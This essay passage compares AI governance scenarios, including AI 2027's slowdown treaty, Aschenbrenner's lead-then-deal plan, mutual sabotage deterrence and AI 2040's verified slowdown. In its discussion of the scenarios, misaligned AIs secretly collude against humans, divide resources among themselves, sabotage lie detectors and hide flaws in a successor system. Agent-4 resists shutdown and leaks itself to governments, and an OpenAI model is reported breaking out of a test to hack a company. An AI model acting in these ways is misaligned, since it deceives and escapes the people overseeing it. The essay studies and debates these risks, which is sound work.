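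China's leaders had no such grounds. AI 2027 considers the possibility that advanced AIs could build good lie detectors for humans, which American officials could use to show China that they were telling the truth about DeepCent-2. But China would not trust an American lie detector, and DeepCent-2 could sabotage a Chinese one.

### Would the AIs really make such a deal?

Gatlen doubts that the two AIs could merge their values in a joint successor. The weaker AI has the same problem as the Chinese government, because it cannot tell whether a more capable partner has slipped something into the successor. Merging the values is also hard because an AI's values are spread through its whole structure. Gatlen estimates a chance of about 90% that Agent-5 would need over a year to extract and transplant its values accurately. By then, humans might have become suspicious or someone might have built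 a stronger AI.

Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery. With the odds given earlier, they could agree to delete the Chinese AI with 80% probability and the American one with 20%. The American AI's chance of ending up in control would rise from 40% to 80%, and the Chinese AI's from 10% to 20%, and neither would have to merge its values. Gatlen concedes that this needs enforcement too, since the loser has to let itself be deleted.

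The scenario's enforcement argument does not fully answer this objection. It explains why an AI would not back out halfway through the replacement, but an AI that hid a flaw in Consensus-1 would benefit without backing out. The objection is more serious for the race ending, where Agent-5 is far ahead, than for a pair of AIs that can understand each other's work. Experiments can't settle the matter yet. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which tests contracts between today's AI agents, describes agents that negotiate and carry out their own terms as largely unexplored.

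Another objection is that the misaligned AIs would win too easily. Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues in *My response to AI 2027* that the scenario implicitly gives the leading AI godlike economic and destructive power very quickly. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters against a biological attack. The treaty matters here because it makes the two strongest AIs allies. Kokotajlo (2025) replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that if all the superintelligences are misaligned, nobody is left to build the defences, and the AIs can quietly do the work badly.

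Commenters on Kokotajlo's post disputed whether such an alliance would form. Lukas Finnveden expected misaligned superintelligences to cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. GideonF answered that one of them might do better by siding with humans against the others in return for, say, 80% of all future resources. Thane Ruthenis objected that humans could neither verify nor enforce such a promise, and that the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. Finnveden agreed that an alliance among AIs was not certain, but thought humanity was unlikely to credibly offer so much. Ruthenis has the stronger case if the AIs are vastly more capable than people. A less capable AI, which could still lose a war, might have to make a deal that humans could check.

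### The 2026 branch with several American companies

Kokotajlo also told Buterin that he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, though at least one would still need an aligned AI. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores such a case. Its author, who signs as Steven, keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. One rival, Elaris Labs, develops a mostly aligned AI called Elara-3. The other main change is that Agent-4 resists being shut down. It lets Chinese spies steal a copy of it, allies with China's AI and then leaks itself to governments around the world.

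An agreement comes earlier here than in *AI 2027*. In December 2027, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if America's AI progress continues. The United States has just regained the lead and is tempted to carry on, but Elara-3 advises it to make a deal. By the end of the year, the United States, China and a few other countries have signed an AI arms control treaty. The AIs have also secretly agreed to give half of space to the Chinese AI, a quarter to Agent-4, and a quarter to Elara-3 and the humans it serves. The American side gets less than its strength would justify because Elara-3, unlike its opponents, cares about the deaths a war would cause.

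The branch deals more carefully with the dangerous months before Consensus-1 is ready. Countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, at great economic cost. They then install equipment that can show whether a server is training an AI, and only later bring in the new chips. The author notes that these measures work only because people invested in them beforehand. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI progress. Once again, the Chinese government eventually falls and the United States leads a world government.

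The similar ending is weak evidence that AIs would choose this kind of treaty. Steven took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* and was surprised to end up so close to it. Steven first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected many nations' interests, but ran into problems with both. Steven also thinks the treaty could plausibly have collapsed into world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the grand treaty a bit too sudden and too optimistic, though he takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the project's games. He also admitted that Agent-4 gives in too easily in the original slowdown ending.

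### A forecast that its authors do not recommend

In a notice on the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it a forecast and not a recommendation, and they do not recommend the race ending either. They wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, so the July 2028 treaty is part of their best guess about a good outcome. They don't say how likely that outcome is, but they say it rests on optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers can solve alignment.

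AI 2027 includes the slowdown ending partly to provoke people who are more hopeful. It says many AI developers, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like that ending, and it invites such companies to write out their own version in about ten pages.

They also doubt that the ending is good for everyone who survives it. After the treaty, the Oversight Committee, the 10 to 20 executives and officials who command America's AIs, holds the real power. The authors find it plausible that the committee gives up this power to Congress and the public, but also that it keeps the power permanently. Kokotajlo told Buterin's readers that he wants countries to govern AGI development together, through a body that would be a single world power only in the limited sense that the UN Security Council is one.

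## Situational Awareness: win a lead, then offer China a deal

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published ten months before *AI 2027*, argues that the United States should first get so far ahead that China can't hope to catch up, and then offer it a share of the benefits. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, American leaders refuse to bargain with China because they are winning. Aschenbrenner's chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* explains why the lead has to come before the deal, and *The Project* describes how the government would gain that lead.

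### From locked labs to superintelligence by 2030

The plan begins with security. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Chinese spies could easily steal American companies' algorithms and, later, the weights of a finished AI. Unless the companies tightened security, he expected key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months. He doubted any private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence, so the government would have to help vet researchers and guard the data centres.

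Aschenbrenner expects officials in Washington to become frightened in 2026 or 2027, and to start a government-led programme to build AGI, which he calls "The Project", between late 2026 and 2028. The leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The companies need not be nationalised, since they could work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

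In Aschenbrenner's plan, allies share in the work. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in making chips, and NATO countries for their industry.

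Aschenbrenner argues that the size of the lead matters most for safety. With a lead of two months, the United States would race through the intelligence explosion without stopping to fix anything. With two years, it could use part of the lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months midway through or moving much of its compute to alignment research. The offer to China comes last, "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". He gives no date, but the rest of the timetable suggests 2029 or 2030.

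Little of this has happened. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI in 2024. But by May 2026, according to Dubach, the companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, no coalition of democracies had formed, and Washington had loosened its export controls. The forecast could still come true, because its window for the project to start runs until 2028.

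### What China would get and give up

Under the offer, the United States guarantees not to interfere in the affairs of China and other adversaries, and shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, these countries accept a nonproliferation regime and safety norms. A parallel offer to a wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies, is more detailed. The United States and its allies promise not to use superintelligence offensively against these countries, which in return give up any superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept limits on dual-use applications.

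Aschenbrenner models the deal on Atoms for Peace, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and expects American military power to back it. Neither chapter specifies who would inspect, how large each party's share would be, or what would happen after a breach.

The nuclear precedent gives the plan less support than "Situational Awareness" suggests. Atoms for Peace was mainly an offer to countries without the bomb. The Soviet Union already had the bomb by then, and later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state entitled to keep its weapons. The United States had offered the Soviet Union a deal in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Under this proposal, the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have taken control of atomic energy, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused,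 and tested its own bomb three years later.

Aschenbrenner would probably answer that a lead in superintelligence would be far more decisive than America's atomic lead was. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage, and could even let a country disable an enemy's nuclear weapons before they were fired. If he is right, China's position would be more hopeless than Stalin's was in 1946, but China would also have more reason to act before the lead got that large.

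### Why Aschenbrenner rejects an early treaty

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of an international treaty on AI safety "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments take AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it, they will also see that a few months' delay could leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted to abandon an agreement suddenly and race ahead, which arms control specialists call a breakout, and each would fear that the other was about to do so.

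The danger of a breakout depends on how much the cheat can gain before the other side reacts. The nuclear cuts of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads. If two countries have 5,000 each and one secretly builds 100 more, it gains almost nothing, because the other can still destroy it. If both have promised to keep none, the same 100 warheads let the cheat dictate terms. Aschenbrenner thinks AI resembles the second case because the technology changes so fast. He imagines an intelligence explosion that fits a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, a country that secretly restarted and went unnoticed for three months would gain about two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

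This is a strong argument against signing a treaty on the eve of an intelligence explosion, but a weaker one against a limit agreed several years earlier, when a cheat would still need an enormous data centre. Aschenbrenner expects the largest to draw 100 gigawatts, which would be very hard to hide. Hiding gets easier as algorithms improve. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that training may be getting at least ten times more efficient every year. If so, an AI that takes 100 gigawatts to train today would take at most 1 gigawatt in two years. Waiting for a lead therefore has a drawback that Aschenbrenner leaves out, because a treaty signed later gives less warning of a breakout. *AI 2040* takes the opposite approach, with an agreement between near-equals before either has superintelligence.

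### Would China wait while the lead grows?

Aschenbrenner acknowledges in a footnote that there would be "a big incentive" to disable a rival's superintelligence clusters before the rival gains a permanent lead, and he wants the project to guard its data centres against sabotage and outright attack. He still expects China to negotiate once it knows it can't win.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would strike first. They reason that a state racing to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it loses control of the AI, which puts everyone at risk, or keeps control and can dominate everyone else. A government facing either outcome would rather disable the project than wait. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

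The rival can start covertly, using spies to read the developers' messages, then having an insider tamper with the training data or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished AI performs poorly. If that fails, the rival can openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or power plants, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the defender has few defences. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. A project in the American desert would be visible by satellite and would depend on researchers, many of whom are Chinese nationals.

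Whether China should wait or turn to sabotage depends on how likely sabotage is to work and how likely Washington is to keep its promise. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Beijing values today's rough balance at 100 points, a promise that Washington keeps at 60, and a broken promise or a lost war at 0. If sabotage has a 50% chance of restoring the balance and otherwise leads to a lost war, it is worth 50. Waiting is worth 60 times the chance that Washington keeps its promise, so China should wait only if it puts that chance above 33% when better defences cut sabotage's chance of success to 20%, compared with 83% without them.

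By this reasoning, Aschenbrenner is right to put security first, since his plan is much safer if the defences are in place before the lead looks threatening. They were not in place in 2026, when IFP found that the leading American AI companies couldn't stop a well-resourced state from stealing their weights. A year earlier, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) had called it almost certain that China had penetrated all of these companies, and had warned of sabotage as well as spying. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the companies could ever prevent such theft without unacceptable drawbacks, because doing so would take years and drive away much of the foreign talent they rely on.

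Deterrence by sabotage has problems of its own. A threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it, and AI improves by degrees, with no obvious point where a project becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues list the choice of thresholds among the problems with no tidy solution. They also note that training runs often behave unpredictably, which helps disguise an attack. But if the victim mistakes sabotage for a bug, it will fix the bug and carry on. In a fast intelligence explosion, a rival might not learn what is happening until copies of the new AI are running in many places.

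### What an agreement looks like under mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues share Aschenbrenner's low opinion of an early moratorium. They argue that militaries want the very abilities, such as hacking, that are meant to trigger the pause, and that without verification or a threat of force each side would continue in secret. They would instead rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain both sides, which requires no treaty at the start, and add agreements to keep the standoff stable.

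The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay vulnerable to each other. The AI equivalent would be an understanding that neither side will build fortified data centres. Each would also place its data centres far from cities, so that an attack would not kill civilians, and make clear how it would respond to a dangerous project. Because each can threaten the other's projects, each can also demand inspections. AI inspectors might one day report that a site is not building a dangerous model while revealing nothing else about the site. The two sides could even share an off-switch.

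A separate set of rules deals with terrorists and small rogue states:

- Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer. Officials would visit sites to check that the chips are still there, and would verify that obsolete ones have really gone out of use.
- Updated chips could estimate their own location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if they cross a border without permission. They could also need regular renewal of an electronic licence, or refuse to connect to unapproved chips.
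- Companies would secure weights against terrorists and disloyal staff, though not against China's full effort. States would agree never to publish the weights of an AI as capable as an expert virologist.
- AI providers would check who their customers are before giving them access to dangerous abilities, and governments would test the safeguards.

China is one of the countries that give up superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's regime, whereas in the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues it helps to keep dangerous AI from others. That role is easier for Beijing to accept and has a precedent in the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while continuing to threaten each other. The proposal doesn't settle what happens to superintelligence itself, but Hendrycks and colleagues hope that prosperity and better relations would eventually let several countries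 supervise a slow intelligence explosion together, with an agreed division of the benefits.

### Could the leader keep its promise, and why would it make one?

The central difficulty with Aschenbrenner's proposal is what political scientists call a commitment problem. America would offer non-interference when, on his account, it was about to become able to overpower any other state. Once it could, China would have no way to punish a breach. A later president could cancel the promise, and so could the president who made it, after a quarrel over Taiwan.

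The language of the plan makes this worse. Dubach quotes an interview in which Aschenbrenner counted "whether the CCP survives" among the things superintelligence would put at stake. A Chinese official who read that would want more than a guarantee. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that *Situational Awareness* is not the neutral description it claims to be, and that treating AI as a contest for national survival helps to bring the contest about. The Chinese government had apparently still not merged its AI companies into one national effort by August 2026, and an American Manhattan Project might persuade it to. Aschenbrenner would reply that visible progress in AI will prompt China to act whatever Americans write. If China does act, it will be hard to tell whether the progress or the American writing was the cause.

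America could make its promise more believable by giving China something America can't easily take back, such as chips or the right to inspect American data centres, while China can still do damage. But that would reduce the lead the plan depends on.

It is also unclear why the leader would stop to bargain, when the president in *AI 2027* would not. Aschenbrenner's main reason for offering a deal is to prevent a last desperate attack by China, and this reason weakens as China becomes less able to attack.

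Aschenbrenner's better reason for a deal is his fear of weapons that many countries could build. He gives the example of North Korea, which the United States believes has a biological weapons programme, and asks what it could do with millions of superintelligent researchers. If AI keeps getting cheaper to train, even a decisive winner will have to stop other countries from building it, and that would be much easier with China's help. This argument would not persuade a president who expected American superintelligence to be enough to stop them without China.

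A government that can't tell how far ahead it is will also find it hard to slow down for safety. Aschenbrenner imagines officials who see worrying signs in their newest AI and consider a three-month delay, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. If the reports are right, the lead that would have allowed the delay is gone.

### Anthropic and IFP on the lead in 2026

By 2026 the idea had moved from one researcher's essays into a leading AI company's policy. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models (training their own systems on the models' outputs). American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, so when American companies make a big advance in 2028, China doesn't match it until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States leaves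 the loopholes open, China is only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through much of the world.

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and says they are most likely to succeed if America has a large lead. It argues that a lead gives America leverage over Beijing, while a close race pushes companies to skip safety work and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results.

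The second reason is more convincing. Anthropic doesn't explain why a government falling behind would respond to leverage by cooperating instead of spying harder or building its own chips. It also competes with the companies it wants Washington to restrict. Still, its position is milder than Aschenbrenner's. It proposes no government project and no final offer, and it objects to the word "race" because it expects no finish line.

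IFP wrote its recommendations after more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked Washington in July 2026 to prepare ways to pace automated AI research. It wants a longer American lead to give the country leverage in negotiations and time to strengthen its defences and move compute from automated research to safety.

IFP puts the current lead at about eight months. It estimates that America and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China but can use only about ten times as much as China can. Washington has approved some chip sales to China, smugglers bring in more, foundries may be producing chips for Chinese front companies, and Chinese developers rent American chips abroad. Cutting off this access would add "several months" to the lead, and stopping distillation would add about seven more, according to an industry estimate. In the best case the lead would exceed two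 years, which would require chip controls to add at least nine months to the fifteen from the current lead and stopping distillation.

Unlike Aschenbrenner, IFP would start talks with China before the United States has won a lead. It wants the US government to use the AI dialogue that began in September 2026 to work out shared guidelines for automated research and to discuss which verification technologies each side would accept. It also wants the network of national AI institutes to work with China's. Its reasons are that theft could wipe out the lead overnight, that dangerous abilities will spread eventually, and that an accident in one country can harm the other.

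Talking early also partly answers the objection that verification takes years to develop. The tension in the plan remains, because the chip controls that would give America more time would also make China feel cornered. The dialogue began with a lead of well under a year, so talks, at least, don't require the commanding advantage that Anthropic recommends.

### How large the lead is

Estimates of the gap differ because they measure different things. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and looked for the first public closed model to reach its score on a combined index of tests. That was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which reached that score 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November. With this method, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

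Other measures give different results. Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October, scored 55 on another index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, according to Barry's October comparison for Epoch AI of closed models and China's GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

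| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best Chinese open-weight model and best public closed model, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | The same for cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| IFP | Chinese and American models, 2026 | About 8 months |
| Anthropic | Lead it hopes for in 2028 | 12–24 months |
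| Aschenbrenner | Lead he considers healthy | About 2 years |

Comparing open and closed models only roughly compares China and America. Chinese companies may have better models that they don't release, and Anthropic reports that they are increasingly holding models back. American companies also have unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than three months. America's advantage in chips is clearer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

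A lead therefore exists, but every estimate puts it well short of two years, and the lowest is close to the two months that Aschenbrenner thinks would leave no margin for safety. The lead also does not keep dangerous abilities from others for long. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and a nonproliferation regime that China joined in 2030 could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

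## The US–China slowdown agreement in AI 2040

In *AI 2040*, the US president offers China a deal in 2029, when the United States is ahead but nobody has superintelligence, and gives up much of the American lead to get an agreement. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants the United States to win the race before it offers China a deal. *AI 2040* is 90 pages long and has six authors, and Thomas Larsen, who started the project, had the final say. They call their recommended course Plan A, "the least bad plan we currently know of". They have kept revising the text since July 2026, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the version online on 4 October.

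Without a deal, companies would fully automate AI research in 2030 and build superintelligence soon afterwards. Larsen gave roughly even odds on that date when the work began, while Kokotajlo expects events to move somewhat faster.

### 2029: the offer and the halt to training

In 2027 Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that changes little. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that a series of shocks from new AI models convinces the government that it is losing control of events. Analysts warn that if the United States slows down alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. In 2029 the president therefore proposes that both countries slow down together.

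China accepts that same year. Its leaders worry about unemployment, social unrest, rogue superintelligence, and what the United States might do to them if it got superintelligence first. They are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would be a gain. The General Secretary in *AI 2027* offered concessions for much the same reasons, and the main difference between the two stories is how the United States responds. The president in *AI 2040* even lets Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in his team's sketches of worse plans, talks fail because the United States won't let China check that it is complying.

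The first year's measures are crude but easy to check. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish their big purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI compute (Alexander's post says the two countries can track down 98.5% of existing chips).

Meanwhile, all new training runs stop. Companies can still serve customers with existing models (inference), while each side installs devices in the other's data centres to verify that nobody is training a new model. By the end of 2029, most of the world has joined the agreement, whose members call themselves the Consortium.

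### 2030: open research and a shared ceiling

Training resumes in 2030 under four principles:

- **Buy time.** Countries slow down whenever they need to in order to be confident that AI is safe, and nobody may start an intelligence explosion.
- **Total research transparency.** Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models. What customers do with the models stays private.
- **Diffuse AI broadly.** With algorithms public and progress slower, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
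- **Reversibility.** Progress comes mainly from more compute, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it has leaked.

Existing companies, such as OpenAI and Alibaba, still train the models, but in data centres that both governments monitor. The United States and China set a ceiling on how capable a model may be, and both raise it at the same time and rate. Each country regulates its own companies, without a global regulator, and other countries can see what it permits.

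Kokotajlo told Lawfare that total research transparency is, in some sense, the foundation of the deal. If every training run is public, outside scientists can spot a dangerous method without relying on a few officials whom a company might mislead or capture. Training an AI with a secret loyalty to its company's owners also becomes much harder.

### 2035 to 2040: the pause and the handover

In 2035 the best AIs match or surpass top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops raising the limit on AI capabilities. Nobody fully trusts these AIs, so safety depends mostly on confining them. They run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Alexander concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

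The pause is meant to put these AIs to work on alignment. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people might do it in a few years.

By 2040 regulators trust the AIs enough to loosen the rules. Governments hand the AIs so many institutions and so much equipment that people could no longer shut all the AIs down. In Alexander's description, elected and party leaders still make policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them unless there was a reason. A careful advance to superintelligence then begins. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

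### Limits on growth and shares for other countries

The slowdown applies to AI research, but the economy still grows faster than ever before. World output rises by about 50% in 2032, and growth reaches around 85% a year soon after. Countries agree to use tradable compute permits to limit growth to one doubling a year. They also agree to confine AI-run industry to special zones that all of them monitor.

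The limit is there to protect the balance of power. Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%. After ten years the American economy would have gained on the Chinese by a factor of

(2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9,

which could be enough to crush China without breaking any rule about AI. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that growth of 50% in a single year is realistic. If he is right, the countries would have less need of this limit, but the rest of the agreement could work without it.

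The agreement also allocates 35% of the world's compute to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to everyone else. Most of that 45% goes to nuclear powers and to countries that have data centres or make chips. Alexander describes the other members as observers with only a nominal vote.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, puts the shares of compute before the deal at 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for the rest. Total compute grows about 200-fold between the first declarations and 2034. If the agreed split applied by then, the United States would have about 90 times as much compute as before and China more than 500 times as much. Everyone would gain, but the United States would go from having ten times China's compute to less than twice as much.

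### Mutually assured compute destruction

The added compute makes a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. If the deal collapsed in a crisis over Taiwan and both countries started racing to superintelligence again, they would have far more chips than in 2029, so the intelligence explosion they had put off would happen much faster. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast. Davidson instead uses five times as fast, an estimate he attributes to the AI Futures Project. He expects total compute to grow 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The table shows how much that growth would shorten an intelligence explosion that would otherwise have taken a year.

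| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Length at 3x per tenfold | Length at 5x per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 41 days | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 4.5 days | 14 hours |

AI 2040 proposes making each country's new data centres easy for its rival to destroy. America builds its new ones in Mongolia, and China builds its in Canada. If the deal collapses, Chinese troops can quickly reach the American data centres and American troops the Chinese ones, and each owner would rather destroy its own chips than let them be captured. The data centres also have kill switches that either government can use, and Davidson describes chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending an encrypted message. The foreign locations are a backup in case someone has tampered with the switches. Compute from before the deal is exempt, so a collapse would leave each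 country with roughly what it had in 2029.

Kokotajlo calls the arrangement a fail-safe and says Plan A could work without it, but at greater risk. He argues that governments afraid of a rival's superintelligence might fire missiles at its data centres anyway, so it is better to give them a way to disable the data centres without starting a world war.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the commentator thezvi describes the idea as a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues described. *AI 2040* goes further by placing each side's new data centres within the other's reach. This makes it clearer that an attack would work, but it doesn't make it clearer what should trigger one.

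### The assumption that America chooses wisely

Alexander explains that the exercise assumes America has unusual foresight and makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when it has reason to. AI 2040 can therefore test the terms of the agreement against a China that cheats when it would benefit.

It also removes Washington's refusal, the main obstacle to a deal in *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* can't show whether a president would make the offer, whether Congress would fund it, or whether the winners of the 2032 and 2036 elections would keep to it. Friedman criticised this gap.

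A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that politicians usually treat AI and China as separate subjects, and that a candidate facing voters who dislike AI companies could simply promise to take the companies over. That promise is easier to explain than a capability ceiling shared with Beijing, but none of the project's plans has the government simply taking over the companies.

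### Plans B and S

AI 2040 also describes four other plans for the 2029 decision point. Plan D is to race at nearly full speed. In Plan C, the leading company spends part of its lead on safety, and a variant called C+ adds domestic regulation. Plan B is to sabotage China's AI programme, and Plan S is to halt frontier development for at least a few years, with no fixed end. Eli Lifland estimated how most of these plans would turn out if the government tried them from early 2029. The last column shows the range of probabilities that five of the authors gave for each plan happening.

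| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
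| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C or D. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo then raised his odds for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut those for Plan D from 30% to 20%.

Plan B resembles Aschenbrenner's programme with sabotage added. The president merges the main American AI projects into one and offers access to any country that joins an American coalition. Other countries ask how they can check that America is keeping its rules and get no good answer. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president must either hand control to the AIs or move closer to war. The authors think a well-run Plan B might buy more time than Plan C, but fear that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip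 the slowdown.

AI 2040 suggests that an alternative, Plan S, might be better than its main plan. In Plan S, a new US president declares that "what we need is for nobody to build god", and China agrees to a moratorium. Existing models keep running, but governments ban large training runs and research into better algorithms. By the end of 2030 the ban covers 99% of the world's AI compute, and progress is at least ten times slower than before. Plan S is also simpler than the main plan, so inexpert regulators are less likely to botch it.

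AI 2040 still prefers Plan A because it expects even a well-run shutdown under Plan S to collapse within about a decade. By then, highly capable AIs would have done years of alignment research under Plan A but very little under Plan S. But a collapse under Plan A would leave far more compute for a new race unless the countries actually destroyed it, so the preference for Plan A depends partly on the kill switches.

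### Who settles a dispute?

In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because safety checks happen before release and would miss whatever a model learned later. The US president phones Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. In general, the Consortium bans whatever most countries, weighted by bargaining power, consider unsafe.

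*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that agreements are supposed to replace such contests of strength with a procedure for settling disputes, like the World Trade Organization's. Officials would want to know what happens between a complaint and the destruction of both countries' data centres. The critic doubts that this gap is easy to fill, because a procedure that suits one side will tend not to suit the other. An agreement between two countries has nobody to break a tie, and neither would happily give other countries the deciding vote.

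Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He said the team thinks that open research and the threat to compute already improve on the status quo. The critic answered that governments may refuse to sign an agreement without a procedure.

US–Soviet arms control suggests that a treaty can survive without a tie-breaker. From 1972, officials from both countries took complaints about missile treaties to a joint commission with no outside judge. But those treaties set fixed limits, whereas the Consortium would have to rule on new kinds of research every year.

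### What each side would have to accept

Open research may be the hardest term for Washington to accept. In *total research transparency would be nice*, an employee of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says it would mean forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to wipe out hugely valuable intellectual property, and giving up much of America's lead over China. The employee expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

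Davidson worries that if the deal fails, China would be much better placed to win a new race, having caught up on algorithms and nearly caught up on compute. Destroying the new data centres would restore America's ten-to-one advantage in compute. That might reassure Washington, but it gives China a strong reason never to use its switch. Davidson is still sympathetic to the plan because he thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

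Beijing may not think it needs a deal. The critic points out that China leads in batteries, robots, power plants and much else, and may not believe that a gap of about eight months in AI could ruin it. Kokotajlo concedes that such doubt would undermine the argument that China would accept a deal, but adds that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want one. The two governments might therefore never want a deal at the same time.

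The public might also object. The critic warns that the monitoring would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI, because the plan guarantees unrecorded use on only a tiny share of the world's chips. Kokotajlo replies that the plan would still work if a much larger share were private, and that surveillance would be worse under plans B, C and D. This reply doesn't explain why the two governments would choose to allow the larger share.

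### Would anyone press the switch?

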